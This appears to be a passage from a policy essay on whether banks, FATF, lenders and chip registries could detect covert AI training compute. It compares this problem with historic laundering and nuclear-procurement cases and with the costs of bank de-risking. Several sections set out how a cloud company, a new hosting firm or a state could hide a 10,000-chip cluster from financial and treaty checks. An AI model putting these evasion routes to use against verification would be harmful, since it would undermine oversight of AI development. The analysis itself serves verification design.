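The argument for using FATF is that it reaches banks, which export licences don't. A US licensing officer can stop a sale from California but can't make a bank in Kuala Lumpur ask why a new company is buying servers. FATF also covers suppliers outside US jurisdiction, which would matter more if China or another country began exporting competitive chips. A transshipment country may also find it easier to accept criticism from a body it belongs to than orders from one of its largest trading partners.

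FATF's pressure works partly because the body is independent, and a campaign over chips would put that independence at risk. In 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly opposed an American-backed effort to grey-list Pakistan, until China and Saudi Arabia gave way. In 2021 India's foreign minister said publicly that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan did have serious problems with terrorist financing, but remarks like that make it easier for any listed government to dismiss FATF's findings as political. If the United States used a nomination to punish Malaysia over Nvidia servers, China could respond by blocking decisions on other subjects, including North Korea.

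FATF's standards call for authorities to have quick access to accurate information on who owns companies. The United States would also have to explain why it permanently exempted American companies from its ownership registry in August 2026.

Poor countries have the most to lose from additional FATF duties. The grey list includes Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, which have few officials to spare and no known part in the chip trade. FATF (2024) changed its criteria to concentrate on larger financial systems, and expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argued in its *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards. A compute rule could likewise apply only to countries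 that import or bill for large numbers of AI chips.

For now, governments could get much of the benefit without amending FATF's standards. If Singapore and Thailand made it a serious crime to re-export advanced chips without a permit, as Malaysia could under its existing system, the proceeds would fall under FATF's current rules on reporting and cooperation. Washington could ask for such laws when it decides which countries to exempt from licensing. The laws would give banks a reason to report middlemen, but would not help with a developer who imports servers lawfully and trains a secret model in the transshipment country.

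## Covert training paid for by genuine businesses

Many companies that could train a model in secret don't need a front company, because they have lawful money and an obvious reason to own AI servers. This leads to the most serious objection to looking for covert compute in payment records:

1. A cloud company, trading house, state-owned firm or wealthy individual can pay with lawful money.
2. Buying servers is part of the buyer's normal business.
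3. The payment therefore matches the profile that the buyer's bank has on file.
4. The violation lies in what the chips later compute, which no payment shows.
5. So monitoring that looks for anomalies finds none.

Banks had a similar problem with the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who moved about $300,000 through American accounts opened in their real names. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, no bank filed a SAR on them and, even in hindsight, none should have. A group of large New York banks later spent two years trying to describe what a terrorist's account looks like and concluded that it couldn't be done. Monitoring software has improved since then, but AML Intelligence reports that terrorists' payments still often look like everyday spending. Banks and authorities also often struggle to tell weapons purchases from legitimate trade,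 according to a FATF finding summarised in a briefing from the Cypriot university NUP (2026).

The comparison is limited because the hijackers' largest wire was about $70,000, while 10,000 H100e of hardware costs at least $177 million. A bank will notice a payment that large, so the buyer has to rely on the bank finding it normal.

### Testing the argument on two buyers

Two companies with lawful money could each use 10,000 H100e for a secret training run. An established cloud company could divert a tenth of the 100,000 H100e it owns, while a bitcoin-mining company with no history in AI could suddenly buy all 10,000.

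The second and third premises are true of the cloud company. It also already owns the chips, so it can divert them to covert training without making a purchase that its bank could flag.

Neither premise holds for the mining company at first. Its bank would probably ask why it was sending $177 million to a server maker. But the company could reply that it was moving into AI hosting, as several miners have done. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began by mining cryptocurrency. A property firm could say it was building a data centre to rent out. Once the bank accepts such an answer and updates the customer's profile, later server purchases will match it.

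Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the law. If only the training is illegal, the premise is true of both buyers. If the law also requires owners to register large clusters, as the draft treaty would, the mining company breaks the law by not registering its cluster, and its payment is evidence of that violation. The cloud company has already registered its chips, so its payment is not evidence of a violation.

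The argument therefore applies to the cloud company but not to the mining company. The bank could flag the miner's purchase, but it would also raise false alerts about honest firms entering the same business.

### Payments that don't fit the cover story

A cluster also needs power, equipment and people, and the payments for these might contradict what the buyer has told its bank.

| Need of a 10,000 H100e cluster | Mining company | Cloud company |
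|---|---|---|
| About 10 MW of electricity | Can switch off mining machines and keep the same bill | No change |
| About 350 network switches | Unusual purchase | Already has them |
| Cooling for dense AI servers | Probably new equipment | No change |
| Repairs, perhaps five times a day | New technicians or contractors | Existing staff |
| AI researchers | Very unusual salaries | Fairly normal salaries |
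| Insurance | New policy on valuable servers | Existing policy |

The figures for switches and repairs are scaled from examples in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). One standard design connects 8,192 GPUs with 292 switches. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days.

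Electricity use is weak evidence of covert AI training at a cryptocurrency-mining company, because mining already takes a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Mining machines also run day and night, so switching to training would barely change the pattern of use. A property firm would find a new 10 MW load much harder to explain.

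Purchases of network equipment are more revealing, because mining machines work almost independently and don't need fast links between them. Salary payments could also be revealing. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring, and estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do frontier AI research. But the researchers could stay on another company's payroll and use the cluster remotely.

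These payments would help a lot in exposing a miner that claimed it was still only mining. They would help much less if the miner admitted to owning AI servers but lied about their use, since an honest hosting company buys the same switches. They would be almost no help against the cloud company.

### Comparing the accounts with the machines

An honest hosting company has customers who pay rent. At the rental price used earlier, $2.50 per H100 per hour, 10,000 H100s would bring in up to $219 million a year. If the mining company used them all for its own secret training run, it would have a large power bill but no income from bitcoin or rent to explain it. A tax inspector or auditor could notice this within a year or so. The company could have a front company pay the missing rent, but investigators would then have a tenant to question.

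The same comparison works much less well for the cloud company. If all its chips were rented out, it would earn about $2.2 billion a year. Even a run of 10^26 operations would cost it only $70 million in lost rent, or 3 per cent of annual revenue. Ordinary gaps between customers could easily explain a shortfall that small.

Outsiders can't estimate a company's chip use precisely enough to detect a diversion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90 per cent range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e for Google DeepMind, partly because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. A diversion of 10,000 H100e would be less than 1 per cent of the width of that range, and a diversion of 100,000 would be about 7 per cent. An auditor would need the company's own records of which jobs ran on which machines.

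### Lenders with a claim on the chips

Many AI companies borrow to buy chips and pledge the chips as collateral. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the investment firm Wing VC, counts more than $20 billion of such loans announced so far. A lender has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to ask questions that a bank processing a wire transfer would not.

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, shows what a lender might learn. It includes standard forms for reports on operations and on construction and installation, schedules of purchase orders and insurance requirements, and provision for a technical adviser. A financial intelligence unit would normally have none of this information when reading a SAR.

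Lenders also care who is renting the chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) describes a loan secured on both the hardware and a customer's contract to use it. Wing VC argues that the contracted payments are the real collateral, since CoreWeave pays about half as much interest above the benchmark rate when its customer is a technology giant rather than a weaker company. That argument is consistent with Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), which reports that banks and investors seem to value the hardware at less than Nvidia does.

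This would make borrowing difficult for the mining company. A lender would probably want to see a customer, and the company can't easily show one if the project is secret. The cloud company could also face questions if it diverted chips it had pledged. For example, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave may reassign the computing power behind one loan only under conditions in the loan documents. But the cloud company could use chips it hadn't pledged, and either buyer could avoid lenders by paying from its own funds.

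Lenders may also know less about the clusters they finance than their paperwork suggests. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) argues that lenders can't see how a cluster is operating, even though its value depends on this. Hydra Host's *Lender Dashboard* (2026) describes a lender with more than $100 million in servers whose only record of them is a spreadsheet emailed by the operator. Hydra Host sells software to fix this, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services, makes a similar complaint about asset-backed lending in general and cites allegations that the car-finance company Tricolor pledged the same collateral more than once.

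Even a careful lender mainly wants to know that the chips exist, that it could recover them and that someone is paying. Morales (2026) reports in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* that creditors worried SpaceX might put the chips in orbit, where nobody could repossess them. The creditors had much less reason to care which model the chips trained.

The SpaceX deal also weakens one of the better red flags for banks, a mismatch between the company that pays for chips and the company that uses them. Here the mismatch has an ordinary commercial reason, since a separate company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them. A bank that treated every mismatch as suspicious would flag some of the largest honest purchases in the industry.

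### Counting chips instead of money

Investigators could instead start with the chips and ask who has them. In the public count mentioned earlier, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips were traced to an owner. The unit appears to be H100e, since Epoch AI's sales estimate of about 20 million uses it. The remaining 4.5 million, equal to about 450 clusters of 10,000 H100e, include 1.12 million that belong to unidentified owners in China and 3.36 million that belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total.

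"Traced" also overstates what researchers did to arrive at the 15.7 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from its biggest customers, then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. This is a reasonable way to estimate a large company's share, but it doesn't track individual chips, so the count would stay the same if an owner quietly passed 10,000 chips to someone else.

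The mining company's purchase would probably go unnoticed within the 3.36 million. The cloud company's chips might all be among the 15.7 million, correctly attributed to their owner, while a tenth of them trained a forbidden model. The count is therefore least informative about the cloud company, which is also the harder buyer to detect from payments.

Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't reveal how they are used, because so many companies rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that those two and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. Most of the rest were used for ordinary work, such as choosing advertisements, but nobody outside the companies can check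 whether a particular 10,000 chips were.

### What inspectors and insiders can learn

A compulsory registry would improve on these estimates by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include such a registry and two include financial intelligence. If server makers had to report their sales to the registry, it would list the mining company's 10,000 chips, and no one would have to judge whether a payment looked odd. It would help little with the cloud company, which could register every chip accurately and still lie about what the chips were used for.

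*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes finding hidden data centres from checking that the declared work at known ones accounts for all their computing. For known sites, it proposes security features in the chips that would log their activity, and devices that would record the data passing between them. Inspectors could also use sensors to measure a site's power use, estimate how much computing it had done, and compare that with the declared jobs. A bank's records lack this evidence, which the cloud company would find difficult to explain away. However, much of the technology still needs development, and until then a determined violator would probably be able to get around it, according to the study.

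Information from insiders is available sooner. A technician who repairs the servers, or an engineer who schedules the jobs, may know, for example, that a tenth of the machines have no real customer. Scher points to an American programme that gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests stationing auditors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so a small team might keep a short training run secret.

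Once an insider or inspector has supplied a name, bank records can help investigators learn more, as they do in the tax investigations described earlier. In August 2001 the US government already suspected two of the future 9/11 hijackers, who had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks. The 9/11 Commission concluded that their card payments could have led the FBI to them if the FBI had obtained the records in time. A covert developer's payments could likewise show investigators which suppliers to question and which buildings to search, even if none had looked suspicious before.

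### When the state is the buyer

A government that pays for a secret cluster from its own budget would also receive any bank's report on it. It doesn't need a commercial loan, and it can tell its auditors to leave the project alone. The replies above depend on somebody being free to ask questions, so they help very little in such a country. Scher treats covert state projects as a different threat from known AI companies, because the projects may have secret data centres and strong security, and inspectors may not know they exist.

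Foreign suppliers can't treat government backing as a warning sign either. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. Companies seem to own most of that hardware. A government could add 10,000 chips for a secret cluster to such a public programme, and the supplier would see a larger order from a known customer.

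Hiding compute in unusual places would require more distinctive purchases. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e on the seabed. The state would need pressure vessels, which are mostly built by large shipyards, and specialised ships to lay the power cables. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables. Foreign investigators could watch both the ships and payments to their operators. But Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely choices, and a state could build those with ordinary local contractors.

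Other governments would therefore have to rely mainly on espionage, inspections and defectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one model for inspections. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which that country cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this power. A reward alone may not persuade someone inside a secret state project to talk, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

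## How long large laundering schemes ran and who exposed them

Criminals and corrupt officials have moved billions of dollars through banks that had compliance departments, auditors and regulators. Their schemes are an imperfect guide to covert compute purchases, because launderers start with dirty money and have to keep moving it. But the schemes give some idea of how long large secret transactions can go undetected in the banking system and who tends to expose them.

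### Eight schemes compared

The table covers schemes of roughly a billion dollars or more. "Public" is the year of the first detailed public account of the money. A bank or government often became suspicious earlier.

| Scheme | Active | Public | Sum | Main method | Who made it public | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI, an international bank | 1972–1991 | 1988 | About $10 billion lost | Fraud by the bank itself | Undercover US customs agents | CIA reports from 1985 |
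| HSBC | 2006–2010 | 2012 | At least $881 million | Drug cartels' cash | US Senate inquiry | Mexican officials, 2008 |
| Danske Bank, Estonia | 2007–2015 | 2017 | €200 billion, partly suspicious | Shell companies | Journalists | Bank reports, regulators, a whistleblower |
| 1MDB | 2009–2015 | 2015 | $4.5 billion | Lookalike companies | Journalists | Banks' questions about transfers |
| Russian Laundromat | 2011–2014 | 2014 | $20 billion | Fake debts upheld by Moldovan judges | Journalists | Unclear |
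| Azerbaijani Laundromat | 2012–2014 | 2017 | $2.9 billion | Four British shell companies | Journalists | The Danske whistleblower, about the same branch |
| Prince Group, Cambodia | About 2015–2025 | 2025 | $15 billion in bitcoin seized | Scam profits mixed with real businesses | US prosecutors | Chinese courts, press reports |
| Singapore case | Unclear–2023 | 2023 | S$3 billion (US$2.2 billion) seized | Forged proof of where money came from | Police | Bank reports |

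The figures for Danske and the two Laundromats come from *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that Danske hired to investigate. The 1MDB figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice. U.S. Senate inquiries examined BCCI in 1992 and HSBC in 2012, and the figure for drug money at HSBC comes from the bank's 2012 settlement with prosecutors. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024, is below the cut-off because the three laundering networks in its case moved about $670 million through it.

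The median time from start to public exposure was six years, with a range of three to 16. This excludes Singapore, where the starting date is unclear. The median also depends on how overlapping cases are counted. All four companies in the Azerbaijani scheme were customers of Danske's Estonian branch, and about $1.2 billion of Russian Laundromat money passed through the same branch. Counting these three cases as one scheme raises the median to ten years.

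Journalists made four of the eight schemes public, relying heavily on leaked files. Government investigators or legislators exposed the rest, although the Prince Group had attracted press attention before American prosecutors charged its chairman. The Singapore case is the only one that bank reports clearly helped to start.

Publicity often came too late to stop the laundering. The Senate described HSBC's failures two years after they had ended, and journalists wrote about the Azerbaijani scheme three years after it had ended.

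### Danske Bank's ignored warnings

Danske, Denmark's largest bank, acquired the Estonian business in 2007 when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo. Over the next nine years, about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia, many of them linked to Russia, moved roughly €200 billion through the branch. Bruun & Hjejle couldn't establish how much was criminal but expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious.

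The first warning came within months, in June 2007, when Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish regulator about possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". The regulator passed this on to Danske, which replied that a recent Estonian inspection had found nothing important, although the inspection had been critical.

In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Estonian branch onto the group's computer system because it would have cost too much. The branch's customers therefore stayed outside the group's transaction monitoring, and many of their files were in Estonian or Russian, so head office had little idea what was happening. Head office also had a reason not to look too closely, because by 2014 these customers produced about 90 per cent of the branch's pre-tax profit.

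Some staff seem to have helped the customers avoid scrutiny. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks in Multi-Billion Dollar*, employees conspired with customers to disguise transactions, including by using shell companies to hide who owned the money. In 2013 the branch also circulated a memo about using Russian government bonds to move money abroad for the unidentified clients of ten intermediaries. A draft warned that the arrangement could be used for laundering, but a manager prompted the removal of those words from the final version.

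The branch filed SARs on 653 of its about 10,000 non-resident customers. Investigators later examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those that showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority suspicious. Estonia's financial intelligence unit therefore knew about some of the problem, but the reports didn't end the business.

The correspondent banks that processed dollar payments for Danske's Estonian branch had more effect. In 2013 one withdrew over money-laundering concerns, though another seems to have taken on more of the payments. That December Howard Wilkinson, an executive at the branch, sent head office a whistleblower report headed "knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch".

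Danske's auditors confirmed some of the whistleblower's allegations. One employee told them that the branch didn't identify certain owners because doing so could cause problems for the clients if Russian authorities asked about them. But two executives blocked an outside inquiry into staff misconduct, and Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that the bank passed his findings on to regulators in 2014.

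The branch closed nearly all the accounts in late 2015, after its remaining dollar correspondent banks had withdrawn and the Estonian regulator had issued a highly critical report. The public began learning about the payments in March 2017. In February 2018, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published the contents of Wilkinson's warning, and OCCRP's *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* (2018) spread the story internationally.

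Bruun & Hjejle also advised Danske on other matters and didn't present its inquiry as fully independent, but the bank's guilty plea in 2022 supports the main findings. Danske admitted misleading American banks about its customers and controls, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. The branch had processed $160 billion through those banks.

An American correspondent bank handling a payment for AI servers would face the same difficulty, because it would rely on a foreign bank to describe the buyer honestly. It could still refuse the business without proving a crime. Danske's correspondents did this, and helped end the flow of money through its Estonian branch before the public knew about it.

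### 1MDB and the leaked files

1MDB was a Malaysian state investment fund. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that senior officials and their associates, including the financier Low Taek Jho, misappropriated more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. In its first complaints, filed in July 2016, the department alleged $3.5 billion, so investigators were still finding more of the money after the scheme became public.

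The conspirators allegedly relied on companies that appeared to have reputable owners. 1MDB was supposed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with the oil company PetroSaudi in 2009, but $700 million went to Good Star, a company Low controlled. When a bank asked about Good Star, 1MDB officials said PetroSaudi owned it. In 2012 more than $1 billion went to a British Virgin Islands company whose name was almost identical to that of an Abu Dhabi state firm.

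Well-known professional firms made the payments look more normal. Goldman Sachs raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB in 2012 and 2013, and its Malaysian subsidiary later pleaded guilty to conspiring to pay bribes. Low also moved about $370 million through a client account at a large American law firm. A bank can see the law firm's name on such an account but may not know which client the money belongs to. A front company buying servers could use a reputable lawyer or distributor to make its payments look more normal too.

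In February 2015 the website Sarawak Report published details from files that a former PetroSaudi employee had copied. That July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that almost $700 million had entered the personal accounts of Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak. Najib denied wrongdoing and replaced the attorney general. The new attorney general cleared Najib in January 2016. Malaysian courts convicted Najib only after he lost the 2018 election.

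A Malaysian bank that reported payments to Najib would have been reporting them to his own government. Investigators in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore could act sooner because much of the money had passed through their countries.

### Khan's nuclear suppliers

A. Q. Khan's nuclear network is a closer parallel to covert compute purchases, because its members had to buy unusual goods and hide who would use them. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, first bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* values the Libyan contract at $100 million, less than the lowest estimate of the hardware cost of a 10,000 H100e cluster.

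Khan's associate in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir, ordered many of the Libyan parts from Scope, a precision-engineering factory in Malaysia. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation on* (2004), Scope's staff thought they were making oil and gas parts for a customer in Dubai. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). To fill it, the factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that needed no export licence from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore.

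Police showed photographs of the finished parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who couldn't confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. A bank clerk would have been unlikely to identify them from an invoice, though AI servers are easier to identify. The police also cleared Scope's managers of knowing what the parts were for, but that finding should be treated with some caution because the prime minister's son was a major shareholder in the parent company.

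Scope sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Sanger and Bonner reported in the *New York Times* that somebody there relabelled the last one as "used machinery" before it left for Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan is Dead* describes similar methods across the network, including false trade documents, front companies in secretive jurisdictions and accounts at banks with lax controls. Some payments avoided banks. Tahir told police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash for used centrifuges, delivered in two briefcases.

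BCCI may also have been involved in Khan's early purchases. SpaceDaily says it played a critical role in financing them, but the 1992 Senate inquiry lacked details of what the bank had done.

Intelligence services were watching Khan long before they stopped him. He began buying from European suppliers in August 1975, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching. By early 2000 British intelligence knew he was at the centre of an international network. It later learned which banks and shipping companies the network used, but Khan was already a suspect by then, so the financial information only added detail to the case.

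The agencies delayed action to learn more about Khan's customers. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying five containers of centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. This was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* Khan confessed on television the following February, according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

Khan's first purchases came 28 years before the seizure, but governments suspected him for most of that time, so the network stayed hidden for a shorter period. The Libyan deal lasted about six years, from the first meetings in 1997 to the diversion of the ship.

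Watching Khan's smuggling network instead of shutting it down also gave it time to do more harm. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that the network sold plans for a nuclear weapon at least 18 months after American and British agencies had identified it and suspected Libya of being a customer.

International rules on proliferation financing are much stronger now, but countries apply them unevenly. FATF found in 2025 that procurement networks still use front companies to buy sensitive goods. Only 16 per cent of the countries it has assessed are reasonably effective at enforcing UN financial sanctions on proliferation, according to *FATF Report on Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes*, a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

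### Why the count can mislead

A SAR can start an investigation without the public ever learning of it, so the table doesn't show that journalists find large schemes more often than banks do. Bruun & Hjejle, for example, could count the customers that Danske's branch had reported, but couldn't publish the reports. Singapore's government, unusually, said that banks' reports were among the signals that led police to investigate in 2021, two years before the arrests.

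The table may also miss banks' successes because they happened early. If a bank closes a launderer's account after $5 million, the scheme never reaches a billion dollars and isn't included in a table like this one. The six-year median therefore leaves out many schemes that banks or police stopped quickly, as well as any undiscovered schemes, which could have lasted much longer. These omissions bias the median in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

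The cases that leaks expose are also a biased sample. Three of the journalists' four successes involved payments through the same Estonian branch, so they aren't three independent tests. But the Danske and 1MDB cases suggest that insiders matter even when journalists get the credit, since Wilkinson worked at the branch and the source of the 1MDB files had worked for PetroSaudi.

### From the Panama Papers to a fine in 2026

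Penalties can come more than ten years after a leak. In April 2016, journalists published the Panama Papers, which were leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. On 16 July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million in a case that arose from them.

The regulator opened its investigation only in 2019, about three years after the leak, according to ICIJ's *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*. The settlement took another seven years. Swedbank's *Settlement with DFS* (2026) says the penalty was for failing to disclose information to the regulator in 2016 and 2018. Morrison Foerster points out that the fine punished the bank's lack of candour about its links with Mossack Fonseca, not the underlying money-laundering failures.

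Other American authorities ended their investigations of Swedbank without a penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed its inquiry in September 2025 and the Justice Department did so in January 2026, according to Willkie's *Swedbank reveals that DOJ ended its AML investigation without enforcement* (2026). Nordea, another Nordic bank, settled somewhat sooner, agreeing to pay New York $35 million over failures that included matters in the Panama Papers (Claims Journal, 2024).

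A regulator can take ten years to punish a bank. The authorities could inspect or shut down a suspected cluster much sooner, long before a court had decided who was guilty. But a bank that handled the payments might expect any fine to arrive after the executives responsible had left, which weakens the deterrent.

### How much money the authorities recover

Official estimates suggest that authorities recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the proceeds laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities provisionally seized 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per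 cent of criminal finances and costs banks and other firms far more than it recovers.

Critics of these estimates, including the economist Peter Reuter, object that nobody can measure total laundered money well enough to calculate a reliable percentage. The UN agency put the total at about $1.6 trillion for 2009, so its estimate that authorities seize 0.2 per cent implies seizures of about $3 billion. That total would have to be 50 times too high for the share to reach 10 per cent, so the conclusion that authorities recover little is more reliable than the exact figures.

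Recoveries can be much larger in a famous case. The U.S. Department of Justice reports recovering, or helping to recover, more than $1 billion of the 1MDB money, at least 22 per cent of the amount allegedly taken. But recovery has been slow, and in May 2026, 11 years after the scheme became public, The Washington Times (2026) reported the forfeiture of another $6 million in assets.

Launderers may be more likely to be detected than to have their money seized, because police can identify them after the money has gone. So Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of chip smuggling eventually comes to light could be right even if authorities recover almost none of the smugglers' profits. Seizure rates also leave out any criminals who give up because they expect banks to ask questions. Hardware is harder to move than money, but seizing a cluster after training would not recover a model that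 its owner had already copied elsewhere.

### Years of laundering and months of training

A developer with 10,000 H100s could complete 18 four-month training runs in the six years that the median scheme stayed out of public view. The next table uses that six-year median to estimate a rough chance of exposure, assuming that exposure is equally likely in any month and that buying and installing the hardware takes a year.

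| Time by which half of schemes become public | Chance of exposure during the run | Chance during purchase, installation and run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7% | 27% |
| 6 years | 4% | 14% |
| 10 years | 2% | 9% |

These figures could easily be too high or too low for a real cluster. Danske's customers made about 7.5 million payments, and each gave somebody a chance to notice a problem, while a developer might need only a few dozen orders. But the developer also needs a building, power and technicians, which a launderer does not need.

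The chip-smuggling cases suggest that hardware schemes may be discovered sooner than large laundering schemes. In the Aperia case, the alleged false statements stopped after about 15 months, which is much shorter than six years but still long enough for three four-month training runs.

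## The cost of adding AI hardware to bank warning lists

FinCEN could try to expose hidden buyers sooner by sending banks a notice listing red flags specific to AI hardware. Writing the notice would cost very little. Most of the burden would fall on honest companies whose payments resemble those of hidden buyers, because a bank often has more to lose by keeping a customer it is unsure about than by turning that customer away.

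### Why banks turn away good customers

Suppose a start-up earns its bank $12,000 a year and buys servers three times a year. If each purchase triggers a $5,000 review, the bank loses $3,000 a year on the start-up even if every review clears it. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million penalty would add an expected cost of $10,000. These numbers are invented, but real penalties can exceed $10 million. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, Morrison Foerster reports. Nobody had faced enforcement for filing too many suspicious activity reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023).

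FTI Consulting's *The Emerging Intersection of Export Controls and Financial Crime Compliance* (2026) says that financial institutions have not historically been targets of export-control enforcement, although the rules forbid financing a deal with knowledge of a violation. The firm, which sells compliance advice, expects regulators to interpret "knowledge" more broadly. A notice on AI chips would make it harder for a bank to argue that it didn't know about a violation.

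A bank can protect itself by filing a SAR it doesn't really believe in, which is called defensive filing. It can also refuse a lawful payment, which is a form of overcompliance, or doing more than the law requires. De-risking goes further. Rosenberg (2023), then a US Treasury official, defined it in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* as ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of managing the risk that each one poses. Rosenberg said that profitability was the main reason banks did this, and that compliance costs affected it.

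### What happened to earlier groups

GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border, where money-laundering risk is high, and estimated that 80 per cent (plus or minus 11 points) had closed accounts for reasons related to that risk. Cash-intensive small businesses were among the customers who most often lost accounts, according to GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018). Some of these customers may have been criminals, so it is more telling that 80 per cent of the banks also limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because such customers attracted extra attention from regulators.

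Money-transfer firms serving Somali-Americans fared worse. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* reports that nearly all banks decided they couldn't manage the risk of serving these firms. Each bank's decision might have been reasonable, but together the decisions left the firms with almost no access to banking.

Charities seem to suffer more from delayed transfers than from closed accounts. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of American nonprofits, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 per cent and account closures about 6 per cent. In October 2026, FinCEN issued a notice on the criminal use of charities, which may have added to their difficulties (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures*, 2026).

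Small countries can lose the correspondent banks that carry their foreign payments. The number of correspondent banking relationships in the Pacific has fallen by 60 per cent since 2011, twice the global average, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) gives declines of 49 to 78 per cent in seven countries between 2011 and 2022. The number of transactions rose in all seven, but their total value fell by 26 per cent in Papua New Guinea and 33 per cent in Tonga.

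Nobody seems to have counted the lawful exporters that banks refused after the Russia notices. The closest evidence is from emerging Europe, where Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, in *Broken Relationships*, studied companies whose local banks had lost their correspondent banks. Exports fell significantly, especially at small and medium-sized companies. Higher sales at home made up for only part of the loss, so revenue and employment fell too, and some companies closed. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) attribute the lost banking relationships to stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules. The companies had done nothing to cause the disruption. An honest Malaysian cloud company would be in a similar position if its bank lost its American correspondent because of someone else's chip smuggling.

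### Reviews are cheap compared with delays

The largest estimates of compliance spending come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. It put the cost of financial-crime compliance at $206 billion worldwide in 2023 and $61 billion in the United States and Canada in 2024. GAO, whose figures are more modest, estimated in a 2020 study of 11 American banks that complying with the main AML law took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the largest.

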